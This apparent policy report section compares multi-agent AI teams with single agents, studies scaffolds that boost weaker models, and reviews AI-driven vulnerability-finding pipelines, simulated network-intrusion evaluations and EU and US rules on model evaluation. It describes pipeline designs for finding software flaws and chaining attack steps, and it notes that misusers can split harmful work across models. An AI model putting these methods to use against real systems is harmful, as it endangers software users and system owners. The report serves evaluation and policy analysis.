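| Arrangement | Turns per task | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Error amplification |
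|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and workers | 27.7 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The amplification factors are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on token use in the run records. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The factors did not help to predict success once the equation included the other measures ($p = 0.658$).

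The direction of the effect is still plausible. Agents forgot facts they had already established less often with a coordinator (an error rate of 8.3%) than when working alone (16% to 25%). Coordination also introduced new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, and these were more common in the more elaborate hybrid team (12.4%) than with a coordinator (1.8%). Independent agents did badly partly because the design joined their answers without comparing them first. A majority vote or a test suite at that point could have given a very different result.

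### Teams that mix strong and weak models

In a smaller experiment on 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks, Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed models of different strength. The six that were peer teams averaged 2 points above uniform teams of the stronger model. One of them, with two copies of GPT-5 and one of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, scored 56%, against 50% for three copies of GPT-5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

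Mixed teams with a coordinator averaged 12.6 points below the uniform strong team. The mixed team that came closest to matching it, a weak Claude model directing stronger Claude workers, scored 42%. The paper gives the uniform strong team's score as 32% in one place and 43% in another, so this mixed team was either 10 points ahead or one point behind. In all three companies' model families, a weak coordinator with strong workers beat a strong coordinator with weak workers, by 2 to 5 points. If this result holds, a team's strength depends mainly on the workers, which do the searching.

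### What matched compute leaves out

Kim and colleagues report an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. AISI's smaller budget for cyber tasks was 2.5 million tokens, roughly 500 times as many, although the two counts may not cover the same things. When an agent has only a few thousand tokens, a few messages use up much of its budget. In a run of many millions of tokens, the same messages would use very little of the budget, and a single agent would have to compress its history many times.

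The single agents and the teams may also not have been closely matched in token use. Single agents and teams with a coordinator both solved about 46% of tasks, but the single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens in total. Perhaps the equal allowance covered reasoning but not messages.

The study tests whether a team makes better use of a small, fixed budget, but a developer with a hard problem has no such limit. A hundred agents can write a hundred times as many tokens in a day as one agent can, so a team can do far more work before a deadline. The developers' best-known results come from teams that used far more tokens than a single agent could.

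### What developers report

In June 2025 Anthropic described how it built Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent plans a search and starts several workers that look for information in parallel (The Decoder, *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*). With Claude Opus 4 leading workers running the cheaper Sonnet 4, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 30% to 57% or from 50% to 95%.

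The result agrees with the one on Finance Agent in that searching for information is easy to divide among agents. But the team also used many more tokens. Anthropic found that token use alone accounted for 80% of the variance in performance, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* attributes many of the gains of these systems to this extra token use. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, Anthropic also cautioned that teams are less effective at work whose parts depend closely on one another, such as coding.

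Teams have still since taken on large programming projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the clearest description of how a large team of agents avoids communication overhead. The theorem had been proved in 1995, and the agents' task was to write the whole proof in Lean so that a computer could check it. Dozens of agents did this in 11 days in August 2026, using about 6 billion output tokens. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together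 effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform designed at Columbia University and elsewhere.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why agents that edit the same files get in one another's way. Changing one theorem forces the computer to recheck everything that depends on it, and agents working on connected passages undo each other's assumptions. Their system stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can alter a statement after publication. An agent can base its proof of a hard theorem on, say, four simpler statements that nobody has proved yet. The proof assistant Lean checks that the hard theorem follows from the four, and other agents can then prove them in any order without reading the rest. A map of all the statements shows which ones are still open.

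In this arrangement the most important messages are formal statements, so nothing gets lost in a summary. Lean also rejects faulty proofs, which stops one agent's error from spreading into another's work. Lean cannot check whether a statement is worth proving, or whether an unproven statement is true, so the agents checked each other on these points. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, these reviews caught several false statements early. On the fourth day, one agent also reviewed another's estimate that a lemma would take days and found that the proof needed a theorem expected to take months. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

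OpenAI's largest effort aimed for a new result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started and took another 17 hours to put it into Lean. The work used about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

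The 10,000 agents worked in groups and could message only members of their own group. They sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 per agent, or one for every 48,000 tokens written. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged direct messages. The setup differed greatly from the peer arrangement that Kim and colleagues tested, in which every agent hears from every other.

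OpenAI's staff also did part of the coordinating. They gave groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and some for a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run, and used OpenAI's coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

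Not all of OpenAI's mathematical results needed a large team of agents. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports ten new results, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity, and the tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large batch of further manuscripts, most of which its model had begun from a single prompt. These are not strictly single-agent results, because one prompt can start several agents. But they show that a strong model with very little organisation around it may be capable of much of what made headlines as the work of agent teams.

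### Separating the team from the model

None of these reports shows how much the teamwork contributed. The Navier–Stokes agents ran on a model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and nobody has published results for that model working on the same problem alone or as 10,000 copies that never communicate.

The second of these matters most. If one agent working alone had a 0.03% chance of finding the proof, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it would be $1 - 0.9997^{10{,}000}$, or about 95%. A team could therefore succeed even if its messages contributed nothing. But if the proof needs more steps than any agent can complete alone, each agent's chance is close to zero, and no number of separate attempts will help. OpenAI reports that staff passed intermediate results between groups and that the winning group used them. This suggests that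 the proof needed more than separate attempts, but it can't settle the question.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the team may have added speed more than ability, although speed sometimes makes a project possible. No agent could hold 13 million lines in its context window, but a single agent could in principle have worked through Prove2Me's map one theorem at a time, and the map would probably have helped it too, as an aid to memory. The agent would probably have needed many months instead of 11 days. The failed early attempts are the closest thing to a control group, but they compare two ways of coordinating a team, not a team with a single agent.

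A proper test would compare a team that communicates, the same number of agents that don't, and a few long runs, all using the same model and the same total number of tokens. The agents that don't communicate are necessary because splitting tokens among agents can help without any communication, as it did on Liu, Mang and colleagues' packing problem. Proofs suit this test well because Lean can identify any correct answer. Each condition would need many problems and several runs, which rules out problems that cost millions of dollars. Problems that take a hundred agents two days would be more practical.

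No one has run a direct test yet. The closest evidence is Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison on data-science competitions, in which teams of agents did not perform significantly better than one agent that could run code.

### Could general ability appear in a network first?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. No agent in this network would be generally capable, but each could pass tasks to whichever member has the right skill or tool. Most work on AI safety assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single model.

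Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue, largely on economic grounds, that a network of AI agents could become able to do nearly everything. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents and then need software that sends each job to the right one. Shared communication standards make it easier to connect agents. The network's abilities could grow gradually as connections multiply, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better program for dividing up the work. The network might also include people, hired by agents for narrow or physical jobs. The researchers worry that nobody would notice, because developers test agents one at a time. They propose watching for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive work.

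Their example is a financial report. One agent finds the news and filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a coordinator writes the summary. This resembles Finance Agent, where coordinated teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. But Kim and colleagues gave the single agent all the same tools, so the gain came from dividing the reading among several copies of one model, not from combining specialists. When they combined different models, the teams mostly did no better than their strongest member, though all the models were generalists and the test covered only web research.

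The range of tasks is a bigger obstacle, because every kind of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, by 39% to 70%. A well-run network could avoid this by giving such tasks to one agent, but it would need a way to tell which tasks to divide. Kim and colleagues' equation was meant to make that choice from measurable features of the task, but its results were wrong for all three new models.

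The mathematical results meet part of the proposed test. Together, the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean did in 11 days what none of them could have done alone in that time. But they were copies of one model, run by one company, in a field where a computer can check every step. The patchwork hypothesis concerns many kinds of agents with different owners, often doing work that is harder to check. The evidence so far supports a narrower claim, that a team can do much more than any member could alone when a task splits into parts and something reliable checks each part before the others depend on it.

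## Weaker models in pipelines built by experts or stronger models

In the mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested, strong and weak models worked on the same task. A strong model or a human expert can also contribute just once, by writing a scaffold that a weaker model then uses without further help. The result is often a pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs and model calls in which each step passes its output to the next. Anyone can copy a finished pipeline, so if a good one makes up for a weak model, a low test score for that model is poor evidence of what people can do with it.

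### Scaffolds written by stronger models

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The tasks came from four benchmarks of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. For example, if Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a shelf, Anna will look in the drawer because she did not see the move. Harder questions involve nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carol will look.

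The strong model, called the builder, worked as a coding agent. It received instructions, sample code for calling GPT-5.4-mini, and 195 questions with their answers. It wrote a scaffold, ran it on these questions, studied the wrong answers and revised the scaffold, using about five such checks on average. When the builder had finished, the researchers ran its scaffold on the full test of 3,900 questions.

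| Setup | Average score on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini with a simple prompt | 48.8% |
| The larger GPT-5.4 with a simple prompt | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds it wrote for itself (average of 6) | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds from all builders (average of 57) | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.5's scaffolds (average of 6) | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the best single scaffold | 91.2% |
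| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

All 57 scaffolds beat the simple prompt. The best result was 91.2%, but the average of 76.3% is a better guide to what one attempt would achieve. GPT-5.4-mini gained about half as much from its own scaffolds as from GPT-5.5's, so part of the gain did not require a stronger model.

Every scaffold forced the model's replies into a format a program could read. Nearly all also identified which benchmark a question came from and handled each benchmark's questions separately, a technique called routing. These measures prevent careless errors. The best scaffolds also did much of the reasoning in ordinary code. In BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, each question has two possible answers, and the right one usually depends on whether a character saw something change. A program can search the story for the sentence that shows this and apply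 a rule. GPT-5.4-mini with the simple prompt scored 50.3% on BigToM, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5's scaffolds averaged 100%.

In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In a run with a scaffold built by Claude Opus 4.7, they answered almost all of them and scored 87.9%, so a much worse model in place of GPT-5.4-mini would have scored about the same. The builder had not seen the test answers, but it had seen 195 questions that followed the same patterns as the rest. Qian and colleagues count finding such patterns as part of a builder's skill, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare builders. But the result gives little reason to expect similar gains on work that does not follow a pattern.

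The remaining errors support this reading. On questions about nested beliefs, the accuracy of the strongest scaffolds fell from 99.9% with no nesting to 70.0% at four levels. The gains were also smaller for a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% with the simple prompt and 87.1% on average with scaffolds from five builders. BigToM accounted for 96% of that increase. On two of the other benchmarks, the scaffolds lowered Gemini's scores by 4 points and 2 points.

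A scaffold can also be too demanding for a weak model. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) studied "skills", written guidance that a scaffold accumulates from earlier runs. It identified 103 combinations of task and skill where the guidance raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered the weaker Gemma 4 E4B's by 8.8. These are selected cases, so the figures are not typical, but they show that advice written for one model can hurt another's performance. The paper proposes rewriting skills to suit the model that will use them.

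### Games whose rules the player must discover

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small computer games that a scaffold's builder cannot easily prepare for. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a few possible actions, with no explanation of what the objects do or how to win. The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is $b$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent earns about

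$$100\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^2$$

points for that level, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25. Beyond five times the baseline it gets nothing.

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether models could build scaffolds for these games and then improve them without human help. They used seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of nine setups. In each setup, the model built three separate scaffolds from scratch and played the games through them. After playing five development games with a scaffold, the model received the full record of its play and could revise the scaffold. It then repeated this process once. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all three versions of each of the 27 scaffolds on the five development games and on 20 games the model had not used, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

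From the first version to the last, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the other 20. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have helped on unfamiliar games. Fifteen scaffolds improved and twelve got worse. Some of these changes are due to chance, since scores from ten runs of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Running every version ten times would have given clearer results but cost about $145,000.

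The models changed every scaffold, although the instructions allowed them to leave it alone. Keeping whichever version scored best on the development games would have given an average gain of 4.53 points on the other 20 games, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

The 2.80 points measure only the benefit of revising an existing scaffold. Scores with the first versions already ranged from 0 to 97 points, depending mostly on which model had built the scaffold and was playing. Lehmann and Vahdati tested the two roles separately and found that a good result required both a capable builder and a capable player. Terra and Luna, two weaker models from the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, did not improve when they played through scaffolds that Sol had built. Sol also scored close to zero when it played through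 scaffolds built by Claude Sonnet 5.

This differs from the theory-of-mind results because someone building a scaffold for those questions could work out the rules in advance and write them into code. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover each game's rules while playing, so a scaffold can help with memory or planning but cannot contain the answer.

People have built much better scaffolds for the same games. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40 points with the final scaffolds it built for itself at its highest tested effort. It scored 100 on every public game with Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann and Vahdati developed with a colleague. The comparison is imperfect because Tycho's designers used all the public games when choosing how it should work. These human-guided successes also involved strong models. GPT-6 Astra, an even stronger model, scored 99.9 with a simple scaffold that preserves its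 earlier reasoning.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and had written working attacks for some of them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. It publicly described a few of the flaws, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Critics then tried to find the same flaws with cheaper models, because restricting one model achieves little if a good pipeline can do the same work with another.

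The best-known test of weaker models on these flaws is in Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, so the company has a commercial interest in the article's conclusion that the system matters more than the model. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, along with some background, and asked them to assess the function's security. All eight recognised the flaw, including the smallest, which used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight explained it fully.

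Fort's article divides security work into stages: choosing which code to examine, recognising a flaw, separating real flaws from false alarms, writing a repair and, for an attacker, building a working attack. The experiment mainly tested whether models could recognise a flaw. Fort had already chosen the function to examine, and some prompts hinted at the kind of error to look for. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

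False alarms were a larger problem. After a reader pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired code, Fort gave six models both versions, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time. Because faulty functions are rare, most alarms would be false at that rate. A program with 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, would produce about 667 alarms. The false alarm rate for ordinary code is probably lower, because repaired code closely resembles the faulty original.

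None of the models built a working attack. When Fort asked how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, they gave plausible answers, but they had no tools and nobody tested the answers. None found the method Mythos used to get around the main obstacle. Fort thinks Mythos's advantage may lie in inventing such methods, though the gap might narrow if the smaller models had tools.

### Searching whole codebases

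A few days later, Fort answered the first objection with a pipeline that received no hints about where to look. *System Over Model* describes three stages. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on each file, a second call uses the briefing to look for flaws, and several rounds of review then try to reject each finding. During the review, the model can search the rest of the code for text but cannot run anything. Fort tailored the prompts to the kinds of memory error common in operating systems.

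Three models appear in both of Fort's experiments, so comparing their results on the FreeBSD flaw suggests what the pipeline added. In the table, a model "clears" the repaired code if it does not report the flaw there.

| Model | Single prompt: finds flaw | Single prompt: clears repaired code | Pipeline: finds flaw | Pipeline: clears repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
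| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the pipeline, the three models found the flaw in 6 of 9 runs, compared with 9 of 9 without it, but they cleared the repaired code in 8 of 9 runs, compared with 5 of 9. The pipeline also had the harder task because it had to read a whole file of 1,653 lines. However, a pipeline run on the repaired file counts as correct if it doesn't report this flaw, even if it raises a false alarm about something else.

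Fort then ran the pipeline on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model, did all the work in ten hours, and hundreds of findings survived its review. With help from coding assistants, Fort examined the 30 to 40 findings the pipeline rated most likely and reported several real bugs to FreeBSD. By the time of the article, its maintainers had confirmed some and were investigating others. All of Fort's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100.

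These new bugs are better evidence than the rediscoveries, because nobody could have steered the pipeline toward them. But Fort does not report what share of the hundreds of findings were real, and the most serious candidate had no final severity rating. Fort also expects this simple pipeline to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

Other companies tested the same public flaws, and their results depended heavily on how they divided up the code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) used a simple prompt to ask five models to find the vulnerability in a whole file, eight times each per flaw. In those 40 attempts per flaw, the models named the right function as the main problem twice for FreeBSD and once for OpenBSD. Given only the faulty function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the FreeBSD problem in every attempt, though Gemini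 did not explain how it arose. Even then, no model reliably gave a complete account of the OpenBSD flaw. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, recommends using conventional programs to pick out suspicious places before a model looks at them.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used a more elaborate scaffold. The model first planned how to split a file into parts, then a separate agent examined each part and could read other files to check its suspicions. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. The companies scored their tests differently, but such a wide gap suggests that the scaffold mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 missed the same flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, so the better scaffold didn't help every model find it. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and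 another in a cryptography library in all three runs, and both only partly solved two other cases.

Vidoc, which also sells a security product, told the agents which file to examine and spent less than $30 on each file. At $30 a file, the 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel would cost about $1 million, so a search with strong models needs a cheap way to choose files. Anthropic had Mythos rank files by how likely they were to contain flaws, while Fort used a model cheap enough to read every file.

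Model rankings also vary with the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested one class of flaw in how programs control access to data. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations without a custom scaffold on the share of known flaws found. However, Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method, and the product that ran it was looking for many other kinds of flaw at the same time, so the low rank is weak evidence about Mythos in general.

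### Confirming that a flaw is real

A pipeline that only reads code leaves a person to check a list of suspected faults. Running the code can confirm or rule out many of them. Niels Provos, a security researcher, built an open-source workflow that does this and described it on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. A coordinating agent reads a running journal of the investigation and decides which specialised agent to call next. The agents read the code to find possible faults, write small test programs that try to trigger them, and move to a full copy of the system only when they need one.

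The first trial targeted a flaw in OpenBSD code that Provos himself had added in 1998. The workflow identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it, so Provos had to guide a stronger model through the rest by hand, then improved the instructions. In a later run, GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, found a previously unknown flaw that had been in a widely used library for eighteen years and produced a test that confirmed it. Five runs with GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens each, compared with roughly 10 million for Claude Opus or Sonnet, but each investigation cost about as much as one with Sonnet.

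Both expertise and model quality limited what the workflow could do. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 could not run it at all. Provos switched to Claude Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the eighteen-year-old flaw was, and directed that analysis personally. Dividing work between models also matters for misuse, since published research has found that people can combine several models, each judged safe on its own, to do harmful work.

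Even the strongest models produce more findings than people can check. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%), and projects had released only 97 fixes. The confirmation rate is far higher than in the single-prompt results from small models, although the reviewed findings may not be typical of the rest.

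### Attacks that take many steps

The difference between models is clearest in attacks on company networks, where an intruder has to complete many steps in a row. In AISI's tests on its earlier 32-step simulated network, Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Zero Energy, the harder network, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design went through a security review and that a model has to find a route by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth run stopped by an infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete it in any finished run.

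On shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra does much better than Sol, but Sol still solves some. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and Sol solved 14%. On the hard ones, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% and Sol 17%, and neither model solved any in the top tier.

A moderate difference in success rates on single steps can become a much larger one over a long chain. If an attack needs 20 steps and a model gets each right with probability $q$, the model completes the attack with probability $q^{20}$. With $q = 80\%$ this is about 1%, and with $q = 98\%$ it is about 67%.

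A pipeline that checks each step, as in tree search, can narrow the gap. If it gives the weaker model up to three independent tries at each step, the model's chance of passing a step rises from 80% to 99.2%, and its chance of completing the 20-step chain rises from 1% to about 85%. But if the model can never do one of the steps, its chance of completing the chain stays at zero however often it tries. Repeated failures would also be risky on a defended network, and Zero Energy was undefended.

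AISI tested what the models could do on their own, so Sol's failures do not show how far it would get in a pipeline that experts had built for such networks. A pipeline can make up for unreliability and include the steps experts already know, but it cannot include a route that nobody has found yet, which Zero Energy was designed to require.

A pipeline can do the parts of the work that someone can specify in advance: dividing a large search into pieces, giving the model the relevant text, putting answers into a fixed form and rejecting findings that fail an automatic test. With that help, cheap models can recognise many ordinary flaws, so an evaluator who asks such a model to search a large codebase by itself will underestimate what it can do in a pipeline. Finding subtle flaws, judging severity and devising new routes through a long attack have so far mostly needed a stronger model, often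 with an expert guiding it. Someone with a weaker model may only have to wait for a better one. In tests of models released up to February 2026, AISI found that models with public weights were closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind, but it cautions that this does not predict whether they will match the frontier's later jumps.

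## What current rules require of a model evaluation

Laws and company policies on dangerous capabilities mostly apply to a model, not to the agents and pipelines that people build with it. Developers comply by assessing the model, usually before release. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have such rules, and the largest developers have written their own. These rules differ greatly in how they treat scaffolds.

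### Four steps in a model-level rule

Any model-level rule has to settle four things:

- Trigger: which models fall under the rule.
- Test: what the developer must measure, and how hard it must try to get the model's best performance.
- Coverage: which versions and uses of the model the result applies to.
- Retest: what obliges the developer to assess the model again.

Suppose a developer's policy calls for stronger protections once a model can break into half of a set of simulated networks. In the official evaluation the model breaks into 40%, so the developer sells it with ordinary protections. Six months later an outside programmer publishes a scaffold that lets the same model break into 60%.

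The new scaffold does not set off a trigger based on training, because nobody has trained the model further. The other three steps determine whether the rule catches the problem. A strict test requirement might have made the developer find the 60% itself. A broad definition of coverage would have made the developer allow for other people's scaffolds, and a good retest clause would have made it test again once the new scaffold appeared.

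### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

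Whether the requirements apply depends on both capability and compute. The European Commission explains that systemic risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that figure as having systemic risk.

The Act gives little detail about testing. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. Providers who don't follow it have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and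 warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. They suggested that the Commission consider other criteria, including capability.

The Code requires model evaluations to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Evaluators should limit the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the developer's own risk scenarios, and the way people are expected to use the model, for instance with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". To judge expected use, the developer looks at the products it plans to build and those it knows people have built on similar models.

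The evaluators also need enough compute for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate time to evaluate most risks. METR's staff spent two to three engineer-weeks just tuning scaffolds for two models, so 20 days is not generous for designing, running and analysing an evaluation.

The standard is demanding but vague, because the Code does not define how skilled or well funded the misusers are. By contrast, it defines an outside attacker who might steal a model as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each, so that budget would pay for something like 100,000 attempts at a hacking task. The Code does not require evaluators to assume that misusers have comparable resources, and a developer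 that assumes weaker ones can justify a much smaller test.

The Code applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", but under one of its recitals the assessment should include the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. Versions of a model with different tools count as versions of the same model. The list of risk sources includes access to other AI models, which brings in teams and pipelines. Developers must also apply a safety margin that takes into account "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and the possibility that the tests did not bring out the model's full capability. The Code sets no size for this margin and requires only that it be "appropriate".

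Measure 7.6, the retest clause, is the most relevant to scaffolds. Each developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if that reasoning no longer holds. Possible reasons for an update include "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" and a material change in the model's use or its integration into AI systems. The glossary defines use as use by the developer "or other actors", so a scaffold built by someone other than the developer can be a reason to update.

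In the example of the simulated networks, the developer would therefore have to reassess the model within a "reasonable time" of learning of the 60% result, while the model stayed on sale. If the developer had made the change itself, for instance by adding a tool to its own product, it would have to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

A developer can respond only to scaffolds it knows about. The Code requires monitoring after release and suggests methods such as watching software repositories and public leaderboards, but each developer chooses which methods to use. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (such as its access to tools) have not changed. A developer might argue that an outsider's scaffold changes none of the three, although the glossary's definition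 of use supports the opposite reading.

A further exemption lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks. These scores can differ by 10 points or more between scaffolds, so a developer that tuned the scaffold for the old model but not for the new one could wrongly conclude that the new model is no more capable. The Code calls for a wide margin for measurement errors, which would reduce this risk.

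### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

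All three apply to "frontier models", which took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. This kind of threshold misses most gains made after training, including those from scaffolds, which add nothing to the count. If a model took $0.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations and reasoning training added 20%, the total would be $0.96 \times 10^{26}$, just under the limit, even though Epoch AI's central estimate for the gain from such training is tenfold.

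Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. If the laws' counting method also gives fewer than $10^{26}$, those models are not frontier models in any of the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the limit by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Such projections depend on public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan thinks are usually too high.

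None of the laws sets a standard for elicitation. In California, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same subjects, but does not require better tests. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a New York State Senate bill introduced in May, proposed minimum standards for the frameworks.

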